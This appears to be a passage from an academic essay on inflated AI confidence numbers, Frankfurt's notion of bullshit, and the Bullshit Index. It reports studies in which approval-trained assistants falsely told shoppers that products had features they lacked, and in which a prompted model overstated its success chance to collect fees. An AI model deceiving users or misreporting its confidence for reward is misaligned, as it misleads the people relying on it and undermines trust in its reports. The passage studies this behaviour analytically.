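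Theories of function support the same conclusion. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that earlier critics, including Fisher as well as Gunkel and Coghlan, didn't fully answer the Glasgow philosophers on their own terms. His rebuttal draws on theories of artefact function, including the philosopher Larry Wright's, which holds roughly that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. If companies keep and develop chatbots partly because they answer questions correctly, then answering correctly is part of what chatbots are for. This defence of chatbots doesn't extend to a tuned number, because the screen shows 82% instead of 70% to get the user to follow good advice, not because 82% is accurate.

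### Confidence that a language model states in words

The tuned numbers so far have come from classifiers or from averaged human answers, where one formula alters one estimate. A language model can also write "I am 90% sure", but it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the 90% may not be a report of anything. There is also no single internal estimate to compare it with, so researchers have to construct one, for example from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree.

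A language model's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to whether it is right, even when its behaviour provides better information. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions to Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, and it got 63% right. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for an estimate based on agreement between repeated answers. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 against 0.82 for agreement, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

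The Glasgow argument fits better here than it does for a classifier. If a model writes a number only because such numbers tend to follow such answers, the number is much like the convincing text of step 3. But developers usually train their models further after the next-word stage, and how well the argument fits then depends largely on what that training rewards.

#### Rewarding guesses and approval

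Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to the way developers train and test models. Like students in a hard exam, models score better by guessing than by saying they don't know. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. The problem persists, and *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, cites the same explanation. It also reports that models are more likely to fabricate answers about subjects that are rarer in their training data, which is where a non-expert most needs a reliable confidence number.

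A model trained this way resembles the exam student hoping for partial credit. Its training isn't indifferent to truth, because right answers earn more. It is indifferent to whether the model *sounds* as unsure as it should, since nobody scores that. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, which he co-authored, proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs c points and the chance of being right is p, answering beats abstaining when

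p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If it follows this rule, the user can infer from an answer that the likelihood is above 75%, but not whether it is 76% or 99%.

Training for approval is worse for stated confidence. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this *reward model* scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. A chatbot can then get a higher score by writing "95% sure" whether or not its answer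 is right, much like the designer who shows 95% every time to increase use.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, calls this structural indifference and argues that approval training gives truth no weight. That overstates the case, because people who can see that an answer is wrong will usually mark it down, so truth counts wherever they can check. DeVilling offers no experiments to show how often they can't. But he is right that well-calibrated internal confidence doesn't guarantee honest answers. In his example, a model is 70% confident in its answer to each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It still tells the user "The answer is X" all 50 times, without mentioning the 70%.

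DeVilling calls a statement bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes on the audience instead of on the evidence. The force of tuned confidence depends partly on both. The Stanford rule sets how strong an impression to make based on the evidence about each case.

#### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, the model answers a question and then states its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability q. Software checks the answer against a reference and gives the model a reward of log(q) if it was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong. This is the log loss from the Stanford study with its sign reversed, but applied to the AI's own number instead of the user's final answer. The reward is strictly proper, so the model gets the highest average reward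 by stating its real chance of being right. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 70% and −0.93 for stating 95%.

The researchers hold the answer fixed and train only the confidence. The formula gives a model the same reward for reporting 0% confidence in a wrong answer as for reporting 100% confidence in a right one, so a model that could change its answers might learn to give absurd ones and report 0% confidence in them. Training made the stated confidence substantially better calibrated, and the improvement extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the training.

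Another method, called LACIE, comes closer to tuned confidence. One model acts as the speaker and another as the listener, and training fits the speaker's expressions of confidence to how the listener interprets them rather than to a numerical hit rate. The table compares the training goals for an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

| What training rewards | Stated confidence that earns most |
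|---|---|
| Right answers only | Any number, since nobody scores it |
| Approval, from people who prefer confidence | A high number |
| A suitable response from the listener | Whatever produces that response |
| The logarithmic score | 70% |

The model in the last row still can't care about truth. By the first half of step 4, its 70% would be soft bullshit, and so would a 95% that it had learned to write because people approve of it. Since that argument doesn't distinguish the two numbers, there is good reason to judge stated confidence by what the training rewards. By that standard, the 70% is an honest estimate when the model produces it, but a designer can still apply a display rule that changes it to 82% before the user sees it.

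## Can a system's indifference to its own estimate be measured?

The rewards used in training are good evidence about a stated confidence number, but outsiders often can't see how a system was trained. They may still be able to check, across many examples, how closely its statements follow its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* turns this check into a score for language models, the *Bullshit Index*.

### How the index works

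The index uses two numbers for each statement. The belief, p, is the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. Over many statements, the index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. For a yes-or-no claim, this correlation is

r = (m₁ − m₀) / s · √(q(1 − q))

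Here m₁ is the average belief behind claims of "true", m₀ is the average belief behind claims of "false", s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true".

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it calls the first two true and the others false, m₁ is 0.85, m₀ is 0.15 and r is 0.99, so the index is 0.01. If it reverses every answer, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01. If it calls only the first and last statements true, both averages are 0.5, r is zero and the index is 1.

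A consistent liar scores near 0, like a truthful speaker, because her claims depend on her beliefs just as closely. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth. The two speakers differ in the sign of r, which is positive for the truthful speaker and negative for the liar.

Few liars are that consistent, though. The model with an index of 1 told the truth about two statements and contradicted its belief about the other two. It might have told those two lies deliberately, because those were the cases where lying was useful. It would still get the maximum score for indifference, because the index is based on what a speaker says and believes, not on the speaker's reasons. Jerry, who tells his friend that he is having dinner with his mother, would also be classed as indifferent if he would say this whether or not it was true.

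Even an honest speaker can score above 0, because she gives the same yes-or-no answer whether her belief is 55% or 95%. If her beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and she says "true" whenever a belief is above 50%, her index is 0.13. A change in the index is therefore easier to interpret than a single value.

### The marketplace experiment

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* measures such a change. An AI assistant advises a shopper choosing between three products. The shopper sees the prices and says which feature she needs, such as an OLED screen, and the assistant has a table of each product's features. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers made three versions of the table, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

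They used a second language model to judge whether the assistant said the product had the feature. To find the assistant's belief, they asked it directly and told it to answer only "1" for yes or "2" for no. They then recorded the probability it gave to the first token (a word or piece of text) of its answer.

The researchers compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after training for user satisfaction. The trained versions came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. That paper used a larger language model in place of real shoppers. The model chose a product and picked which of two conversations it preferred. As training went on, the simulated shopper's satisfaction ratings rose while the value of its purchases fell. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. In the marketplace,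 the average for Llama 2 ended below zero, which is worse than if the simulated shoppers had bought nothing.

The trained assistants told most shoppers that the cheapest product had what they wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 made this claim.

| What the assistant's table contained | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
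| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2's figures rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when there was no information and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked the feature. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The association between the claims and the table itself, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

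The researchers conclude that the model became, in the words of the project's website, "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about the facts. The rise in the index supports this, because a model that had only acquired false beliefs could still have reported them faithfully.

It is less clear that the result is bullshit rather than lying. An assistant that says a feature is there when it has no information about it resembles the car salesman who has no idea whether his deals are the best in town. But an assistant that says the feature is there when it has a table that lists it as missing is contradicting its information, which looks like a lie if the assistant has beliefs and makes assertions at all. A single index over all the cases can't separate these two failings, though the individual rows of the results table partly can.

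Other reasons for caution are that both models are small and old (Llama 2 dates from 2023) and that a language model did the judging. *Machine Bullshit* also reports a study in which 1,200 people looked for four kinds of misleading language in assistants' replies. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated the four kinds of language and not the index, so their low agreement casts little doubt on the rise of 0.285.

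*Paltering*, one of the four kinds, means misleading someone with true statements, and it did the most damage after training. A palterer's explicit claims can all match her beliefs, so an assistant could palter constantly and score close to 0. The politician who dodges the question about judges would also score close to 0.

GPT-4o, a much stronger model than either Llama, scored 0.987 on a separate set of scenarios, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952. These scores are less alarming than they look, because the test used only scenarios with bad news about a product and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. The right claim was therefore the same every time. An assistant that always disclosed the bad news would have no index, because a claim that never varies can't correlate with anything. The results also seem to contain a misplaced decimal point. They list a correlation of −0.48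 beside the index of 0.952, but the formula would give 0.52 for that correlation.

### What counts as the model's belief

The index is only as good as its measure of belief, and first-token probability is a doubtful measure. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, chatbots' first-token probabilities often pointed to a different answer from the one they wrote. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example of this mismatch from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Asking for a single digit, as the marketplace researchers did, should reduce the problem, since the model is then less likely to begin with something like "Sure".

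The wording of the question also affects the result. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a model's answer fixed and changed the text before it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The answers' ranking by probability changed too, which can alter a correlation considerably, whereas doubling every probability would not.

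It may be better to infer a belief from many answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1 and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. So there are reasonable grounds for attributing beliefs to strong models, at least on questions like these, but weaker grounds for models like those in the marketplace.

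Even when a system has a usable internal signal, its stated confidence may not follow it. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asked two models to rate their own translations and found little or no correlation between the ratings and the probabilities of the words they had chosen. Substituting these ratings for the yes-or-no claims would give an index near 1, although nobody had tuned the ratings to influence a user. The models may have been bad at reporting their uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests another explanation. Its researchers could predict both a model's stated confidence and its token-based confidence from activity inside the network, but largely from different parts of that activity. They take each to be an incomplete reading of a richer signal, in which case the two could disagree without the model being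 indifferent to its own estimate.

A high confidence number might also express how firmly a model could defend an answer, while the user takes it as the chance that the answer is correct. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When the answers were deceptive, the models often said they could defend them firmly while rating them unlikely to be correct.

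### Applying the index to display rules

These difficulties are much smaller for a system that computes an internal estimate and passes it through a display rule, because the estimate is on record and nobody has to infer it. The displayed number can replace the yes-or-no claim, and the index becomes one minus the absolute correlation between the estimate and the display. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't use the index this way, so the results below extend its method and are not findings from the paper.

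The table uses the earlier example, in which the AI's estimate is 55%, 70% or 90%, each equally often. The Brier penalty rises as the displayed numbers move away from the estimates.

| Display rule | Shown for 55%, 70% and 90% | Bullshit Index | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, truthful | 55%, 70%, 90% | 0 | 0.183 |
| Ten points added | 65%, 80%, 100% | 0 | 0.193 |
| B, stretched | 60%, 82%, 95% | 0.03 | 0.189 |
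| Minimal rule | 55%, 80%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.186 |
| C, two-valued | 50%, 95%, 95% | 0.18 | 0.205 |
| Calibrated, two-valued | 55%, 80%, 80% | 0.18 | 0.189 |
| D, constant | 95%, 95%, 95% | None | 0.258 |

The index clearly separates rule B from rule C. Rule B is invertible and scores close to 0, while rule C has a weaker correlation because it shows 95% for two different estimates.

But a rule can score 0 without being honest. Adding ten points to every estimate leaves the correlation perfect, although all three displayed numbers are then wrong. With the added points, the user in the example follows the 70% recommendations, so the team gets 75% of cases right, the most any rule achieves. A designer who cared only about the team's decisions could choose this rule and get the same score as a designer who reported every estimate faithfully.

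The index can also put two rules in the wrong order. The minimal rule changes only one number but scores worse than rule B, because correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and raising only the middle number bends the line more. When a display has only two values, the correlation depends on which estimates share a value, not on what the values are, so the display with the calibrated 80% gets the same score as the one with the exaggerated 95%.

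Rule D should be the easiest case, since its number has nothing to do with the estimates, but its score is undefined. Calculating the correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation of the displayed numbers, which is zero for a constant. Defining the score of a constant display as 1 would fix only displays that never vary at all. A designer could instead show 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.3%, which would score 0.01 even though hardly any user would notice the variation.

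A different correlation doesn't solve the problem. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* uses a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the numbers. Any rule that always shows a higher number for a higher estimate then scores 0, however much it exaggerates.

The index is a reasonable test of whether a display still depends on the system's estimate, though displays that barely vary need a separate check. It can't detect an objective that ignores accuracy, because such an objective may still produce a display that follows the estimate perfectly. Detecting one requires knowing what the designer was maximising, or whether she would have accepted a more accurate number that worked just as well.

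### An agent that gains from exaggerating

Researchers can also give a system a known estimate and a reason to misreport it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this with a game between an AI agent and a user.

The user has a task that is worth 1 to her if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent has access to its true chance of success, which is either 85% or 15%, and reports one of those two numbers to her. If she could see the true chance, she would delegate whenever it was above 60%. The agent earns its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

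There are two rounds, so the agent also has a reputation to protect. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its real chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most. The user revises her opinion on both points after each round, but if she didn't delegate, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

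Honest reporting isn't an *equilibrium* of this game, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. If an agent reports 85% and fails, the user will think it was unlucky, since that should happen 15% of the time, and its reputation for honesty won't suffer. So an agent with a 15% chance of success can report 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In the last round there is no future reputation to protect, so a strategic agent that can still win the user's trust has no reason to admit a low chance.

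If a single failure in the first round would lose the user's trust, and the agent cares enough about the second fee, the agent exaggerates only some of the time. It may even understate a good chance, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

The researchers then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so bad estimation couldn't explain a false report. Over nearly 4,000 trials, with different levels of trust and different weights on the two rounds, the model reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%. It almost never made the opposite mistake, reporting 85% on 98% of the tasks where that was its true chance.

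The prompt described the model as "strategic", stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed the model to maximise its payoff. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a model does with an incentive and permission to mislead, not of how often models exaggerate unprompted. The rate of exaggeration also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across the five versions of the prompt that produced usable rates. The headline result came from the version with the lowest rate.

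Easy and hard tasks came up equally often, so these reports would have a Bullshit Index of about 0.50. The index is middling because the model mixed true reports with false ones, not because it was partly indifferent to its estimate. It worked out the payoff for each report, and when the two payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. On the hard tasks, it often gave a number it had been told was false, to get a user to rely on it. If either of Frankfurt's terms applies here, *lying* fits better than *bullshit*.

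The same model also exaggerated when estimating its own chances. The researchers gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once outside the game and once inside it. In the game, its average stated confidence rose from 82% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons they couldn't identify. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9, and 56% of its reports in the game were exactly 100%.

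### How much the exaggeration costs

An honest agent would benefit a user, compared with her doing every task herself. Arghal and colleagues calculated that she would lose 68% of that benefit if she took the exaggerated reports in the first experiment at face value.

They then split this loss by asking how a user would fare if she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated. She could avoid some of the loss by discounting its reports. But when an agent reports 85% for every good task and for more than half of the bad ones, she can't tell which of the tasks rated 85% are bad. This lost information accounted for 71% of the total loss. Across prompts, the loss also depended on how much a user could still learn about the task from the report, not only on how often the report was false.

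The calculations simulated the user with a formula for perfect belief revision, so no person read the reports. The researchers measured only the agent's first-round reports. For the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs, they assumed that a strategic agent always reports the high number. The 68% is therefore best read as the result of a model of delegation, not as an estimate of what real users lose.

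It also doesn't carry over to most tuned displays, because the agent in the game is trying to earn fees, and it earns the same 0.10 whether or not its work is any good. Its interests therefore resemble those of the designer who shows 95% every time to increase use, whereas the designers of rules B and C want the user to decide well.

The loss can still be divided in the same way. If the user in the earlier example had the right threshold, 65%, she would gain ten points of accuracy from rule A, B or C, but a third less from rule D. Knowing that the system used rule D wouldn't help her, because on average the recommendations marked 95% would still be right more often than she is. She would go on following all of them, including the ones that are right only 55% of the time.

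## Is indifference to accuracy worse than a deliberate false report?

Suppose two companies each show a doctor 87% beside a diagnosis that has a 72% chance of being right. One company knows the true figure and hides it. The other chose 87% for its effect on doctors and never checked whether it was accurate. The doctor sees the same number and makes the same decision in both cases. If one company is worse, the reason must be the character of the people who chose the number, how they treated the doctor, or how much anyone can trust such numbers afterwards.

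The person with the worst attitude to truth doesn't necessarily tell the worst lies. Frankfurt reports in *On bullshit* that St Augustine, who sorted lies into eight types, thought that only people who lie for the pleasure of it are liars in the strict sense. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that Augustine nevertheless considered three of the other types more serious sins.

### Frankfurt's case against the bullshitter

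Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" mainly because of what it does to the person who produces it. Honest people and liars both consult their beliefs about the facts before they speak, so even someone who lies often keeps practising telling true from false. A bullshitter pays attention only to what it suits him to say. If he does this often enough, Frankfurt thinks, his normal habit of paying attention to how things are may weaken or disappear.

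Bullshit can also spread further than a lie, because a liar usually wants to insert one particular falsehood, while a bullshitter is willing to fake the context too. In a postscript to the essay, Frankfurt adds that civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the difference between true and false. Robison-Greene (2025) takes up this concern in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* and argues that new technology has increased the amount and danger of bullshit.

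Reitsma doubts the argument about habit. The argument requires what he calls global indifference, which affects everything a person thinks about, whereas most bullshitters are indifferent only to something in particular. Edwina, who never asked whether the diet pill in her commercial was safe, might still be an expert on German Romantic poetry. Her job even gives her a reason to keep track of the facts, since she has to know what viewers are ready to believe in order to persuade them. If her grip on reality did weaken, she would probably be the first to suffer, which would make bullshitting foolish without making it morally worse than lying.

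A designer who tunes confidence numbers is much like Edwina. The designer needs good data on how users respond and, if she wants them to decide well, on which recommendations were right. This work is unlikely to make her careless about facts in general.

### What habit could a company lose?

Frankfurt was writing about individuals. In a company, the nearest thing to a habit of attending to the facts is a routine in which staff record the system's estimate for each recommendation, later check the estimates against the outcomes, and make somebody responsible for acting when the two diverge. Tuning doesn't have to end this routine. The Stanford researchers, for example, measured the calibration of their advice before they altered it. But a company that tunes its display can operate without such a routine, and may not notice that it lacks one.

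The AI in the earlier example gives estimates of 55%, 70% or 90%, each equally often. Its user is right 65% of the time on her own and follows anything marked 80% or more. Suppose a software update makes the AI less accurate on the cases it marks 70%, so that it is now right on only 60% of them but still estimates 70%.

A company that compares estimates with outcomes will find the ten-point gap directly. A company that uses the stretched display, rule B, and watches only the team's accuracy will see it fall from 75% to 71.7%. It can then try other displays until it finds one that marks the middle group below 80%, which raises accuracy to 73.3%. No display could now do better, but nobody has discovered that the estimates are wrong. A company that shows 95% every time to increase use is in a worse position, because it watches only use. Its users' accuracy falls from 71.7% to 68.3%, but they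 use the system as much as before, so the company sees no change.

A company that lies about its calibration normally has to know what the calibration is, so an auditor or a new manager could find the true figures in its records. An indifferent company may not have those figures at all. Frankfurt's argument therefore works better for companies than Reitsma's criticism suggests, because a company can stop checking its calibration without becoming careless about anything else. But the argument applies only to companies that have stopped checking.

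### Webber's defence of the bullshitter

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, ranks lying as worse than indifference to accuracy. He starts from the difference between what people say and what they imply, and asks how much you can still believe a person after catching her out.

In a well-known television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the former British home secretary Michael Howard twelve times in two minutes whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard never said yes or no, but his answers suggested that he hadn't. Viewers learned not to rely on what he hinted, but they also saw that he would rather look evasive than say something false. Webber thinks this may even have made Howard's direct statements more credible.

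Lying does more damage because trust in a speaker's hints depends on trust in her statements. People read a hint into what she says only because they assume she is cooperating, and a cooperative speaker wouldn't normally assert what she doesn't believe. Her statements may still be trustworthy even if her hints aren't.

Webber then divides trust in a person's statements into two assumptions: that she says only what she believes, and that she doesn't say what she disbelieves. The difference matters when she has no belief either way, which Webber considers the central case of bullshit. The table shows what listeners can still assume about a speaker after they catch her.

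| Caught doing this | She says only what she believes | She doesn't say what she disbelieves | Her hints are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading by hints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bullshitting | No | Yes | No |
| Lying | No | No | No |

The assumption that survives bullshitting lets listeners challenge the speaker by asking whether she believes what she said. Webber remarks that the simplest way to ask is to say "Bullshit!" The speaker must then admit that she doesn't believe it, avoid the question, or start lying, and she has the same reason as Howard not to lie.

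Webber concludes that, other things being equal, people should condemn bullshit more than misleading hints but less than lies. Often they aren't equal, and he says that bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie told to keep a party a secret.

His defence fits the company that never checked its 87%. A hospital could ask whether recommendations marked 87% are right 87% of the time, and an honest company would have to say it didn't know, which would be useful to the hospital. But the trust that survives does very little to help a doctor reading the screen decide whether to follow the advice, because she can assume only that the company doesn't believe the number is wrong.

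### Why the defence fails when the system has an estimate

The defence fails when the designer knows that the displayed number contradicts the system's estimate. Webber accepts that anyone who says what she believes is false is a liar, whether or not the falsehood matters to her purpose. Frankfurt's later remark that an advertiser can lie and bullshit at once, which Stokke and Fallis also quote, supports this view.

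The designer of rule B may never see a particular patient's case, but she knows that whenever a screen shows 82%, the actual estimate is lower. Even if she cares little about accuracy, she has lost the credibility that, according to Webber, a bullshitter keeps.

Suppose the company that chose 87% by trial and error now compares it with the estimates its system has already computed. If the company finds that 87% is too high and keeps showing it, it becomes a liar, which on Webber's view is worse than the bullshitter it would have remained by not checking. Webber's ranking therefore favors a company that doesn't check, even though checking is easy. Frankfurt's ranking has the opposite problem, because a company that checks and then deceives people anyway would count as a lesser enemy of truth than one that never checks. Neither ranking is a good basis for blaming a company that could easily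 have found out its number was too high.

### Hints and insinuations

A designer can also mislead people with an accurate number. The calibrated display that shows 80% for estimates of both 70% and 90% is accurate for the group as a whole, but it suggests that the system's estimate for each patient is 80%, which the designer knows is false. By Webber's standard, this is a misleading hint, the mildest of his three offences.

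Kotzee agrees with Webber that people can bullshit by hinting, but he argues that we still need Frankfurt's idea of indifference to tell such bullshit from ordinary misleading hints. In his example, a professor discourages a student from accepting a place at a rival university by mentioning rumours about it. The student might conclude that the place is unsafe, that its reputation has suffered, or simply that she should go elsewhere. The professor doesn't know whether the rumours are true or care which conclusion she draws. If he believed that what he was hinting was false, he would be misleading her but not bullshitting. The designer of the 80% display is likewise misleading people rather than bullshitting, because she knows each estimate behind it.

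Reitsma would probably call the 80% display bullshit. He thinks the most important difference is that liars state a false claim whereas bullshitters insinuate it. In his example, Edwina's colleagues Ed and Winnie know that nobody has proved the diet pill safe. The commercial suggests that scientists have approved the pill but never says so, so he counts all three as bullshitting, though only Edwina is indifferent. Ed also lies when someone asks him about the commercial and he replies that the pill has met the most rigorous scientific standards. If bullshit were defined by carelessness, Ed and Winnie wouldn't be bullshitting, and Reitsma sees no reason to accept that.

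He does offer one reason to think bullshitting is worse than lying. An accuser can quote a liar's words as evidence, but someone accusing a person of insinuation must also show that the person meant to convey something they never said. Offences that are harder to prove generally need heavier penalties to deter people. This argument applies well to confidence numbers. Given enough outcomes, anyone can discover that recommendations marked 82% are right only 70% of the time, whereas the 80% display would pass the same check every time.

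But Reitsma doesn't think bullshit is always more harmful. Real deception usually mixes truths, lies and insinuations, and there is often no way to tell which did the damage. He also doubts that people like Edwina stay ignorant for long. If someone asks whether she has made sure the pill is safe, she will probably notice that she hasn't read any medical studies. If she keeps suggesting that it is safe, she will be doing so knowingly.

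### Can people afford to ignore bullshit?

In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the philosopher Quassim Cassam replies to Frankfurt by asking what could be more dangerous than an inveterate liar like Hitler or Goebbels, whose colossal falsehoods promoted policies that killed millions. He writes that bullshitters look relatively harmless by comparison, and that we need not take them seriously. The comparison is unfair, because much of the horror comes from the aims these men's lies served. To rank the two failings, we would need to compare a liar and a bullshitter with the same aim.

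Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, describes three experiments by the psychologist John Petrocelli and two colleagues that bear on whether people dismiss bullshitters. In one, 204 students rated how likely each of 42 statements was to be true; half were false. Students gave the highest ratings when they thought the source was an average person, lower ratings when they thought it was a known bullshitter, and the lowest when they thought it was a known liar.

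That difference could be rational, because a liar's statements are probably false, while a bullshitter's may well be true. The other two experiments, with 293 and 318 students, are more worrying. They tested the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it several times. Warning students before they read the statements that the author had included lies or had ignored the truth largely removed the effect. Students warned only afterwards corrected their judgments if the warning was about lies, but if it was about bullshit, they kept rating repeated false statements as true. The same thing happened in the last experiment, where the researchers told everyone that exactly half the statements were false.

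*Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022) found a similar difference in earlier work on persuasion. People's attitudes stayed closer to a message when a warning called the message bullshit than when the warning called it dishonest, both immediately and after a delay.

These results complicate Webber's defence, because the remaining credibility he counts in the bullshitter's favour may also be why people still believe her false statements after a correction. The evidence for this is limited. Petrocelli points out that he tested labels and neutral trivia, and that no participant watched a person actually bullshit. A doctor using a tuned display gets no such label. If the findings do apply to confidence numbers, a hospital should explain a display rule before staff start using the system, because explaining it later may not undo beliefs they have already formed.

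Cassam also doubts that carefully planned bullshit is really bullshit. His example is the claim, made by the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, that the country sent the EU £350 million a week. That was the gross figure, and the net figure was closer to £175 million. Dominic Cummings, one of the campaign's architects, said it used the gross figure to provoke an argument, because he expected most voters to find even the net figure too high. Voters could at least hear the other side's number, but when a designer replaces 72% with 87%, users see only the 87%.

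### What knowing the rule can undo

The arguments so far have mostly been about speakers, but we can also compare the two failings by asking what a reader could still learn from the number if she found out how the designer chose it.

A consistent false report can be harmless to someone who knows the rule. The Stanford display rule multiplies the log-odds of the estimate by α and adds β, so a reader can reverse it:

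log-odds of the estimate = (log-odds of the displayed number − β) / α

With α = 1 and β = 1, a displayed 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.39, which corresponds to an estimate of about 60%. Every displayed number is too high, but the original estimate can be recovered from it. No formula can do this for rule C, which shows 95% for estimates of both 70% and 90%, or for rule D, which always shows 95%.

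To see the harm this does, suppose two doctors use the AI when its estimates are 55%, 70% and 90%. On her own, one doctor is right 75% of the time and the other 85%. Each follows the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. The table shows the percentage of cases each doctor gets right with the AI's help, first if she believes the displayed number and then if she knows the rule.

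| Display rule | 75% doctor, face value | 75% doctor, knows rule | 85% doctor, face value | 85% doctor, knows rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, truthful | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| B, stretched | 78.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| C, two-valued | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| D, constant | 71.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 85.0% |

A doctor who knows the rule can undo all the harm that rule B does. With rule C, the 85% doctor learns to ignore the AI and does as well as she would alone, but she can't pick out the recommendations that are 90% likely to be right. Rule C worked perfectly for the 65% user in the original example, who didn't need the distinction it discards, but it fails these doctors because they do need it. With rule D, neither doctor can do better than working without the AI.

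On this measure, indifference can do more damage than systematic falsehood. A designer who cares only about her test users' decisions has no reason to preserve information that doesn't affect those decisions. Rules B and C gave her the same result, so she might choose either.

But the argument compares rules, and a designer's motive is only a rough guide to the rule. The designer of rule B may be just as indifferent to accuracy as the designer of rule C. Lying can also destroy information. Arghal and colleagues found that lost information caused most of the harm when an agent exaggerated only some of its chances of success. Even a reluctant liar who distorts as little as possible may destroy some information. If the AI also produced estimates of 75%, this liar would raise both those and the 70% estimates to 80%, just enough to get the 65% user to follow them, and nobody could then tell the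 two apart.

Rounding can have the same effect. With α = 1 and β = 3, estimates of 80% and 90% would both appear as 99% on a screen that shows whole percentages, so users couldn't recover the original estimate from the displayed number, even though the formula is reversible.

#### Users rarely know the rule

One objection is that a false number can still do harm even if someone could in principle correct it. Companies rarely tell users how they altered a number. Rule B is the easiest to undo, but its designer has a particular reason to keep it secret, because the 65% user stops following the 70% recommendations once she understands what 82% means.

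People can sometimes work out a correction without being told. Li and Steyvers made their overconfident display by adding 1 to the average log-odds of an ordinary one, the same shift as β = 1. Participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers as correct in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. In the researchers' model of this learning, which has the same form as the formula above, people multiply the displayed log-odds by one number, add another, and adjust both numbers each time they learn whether the AI was right.

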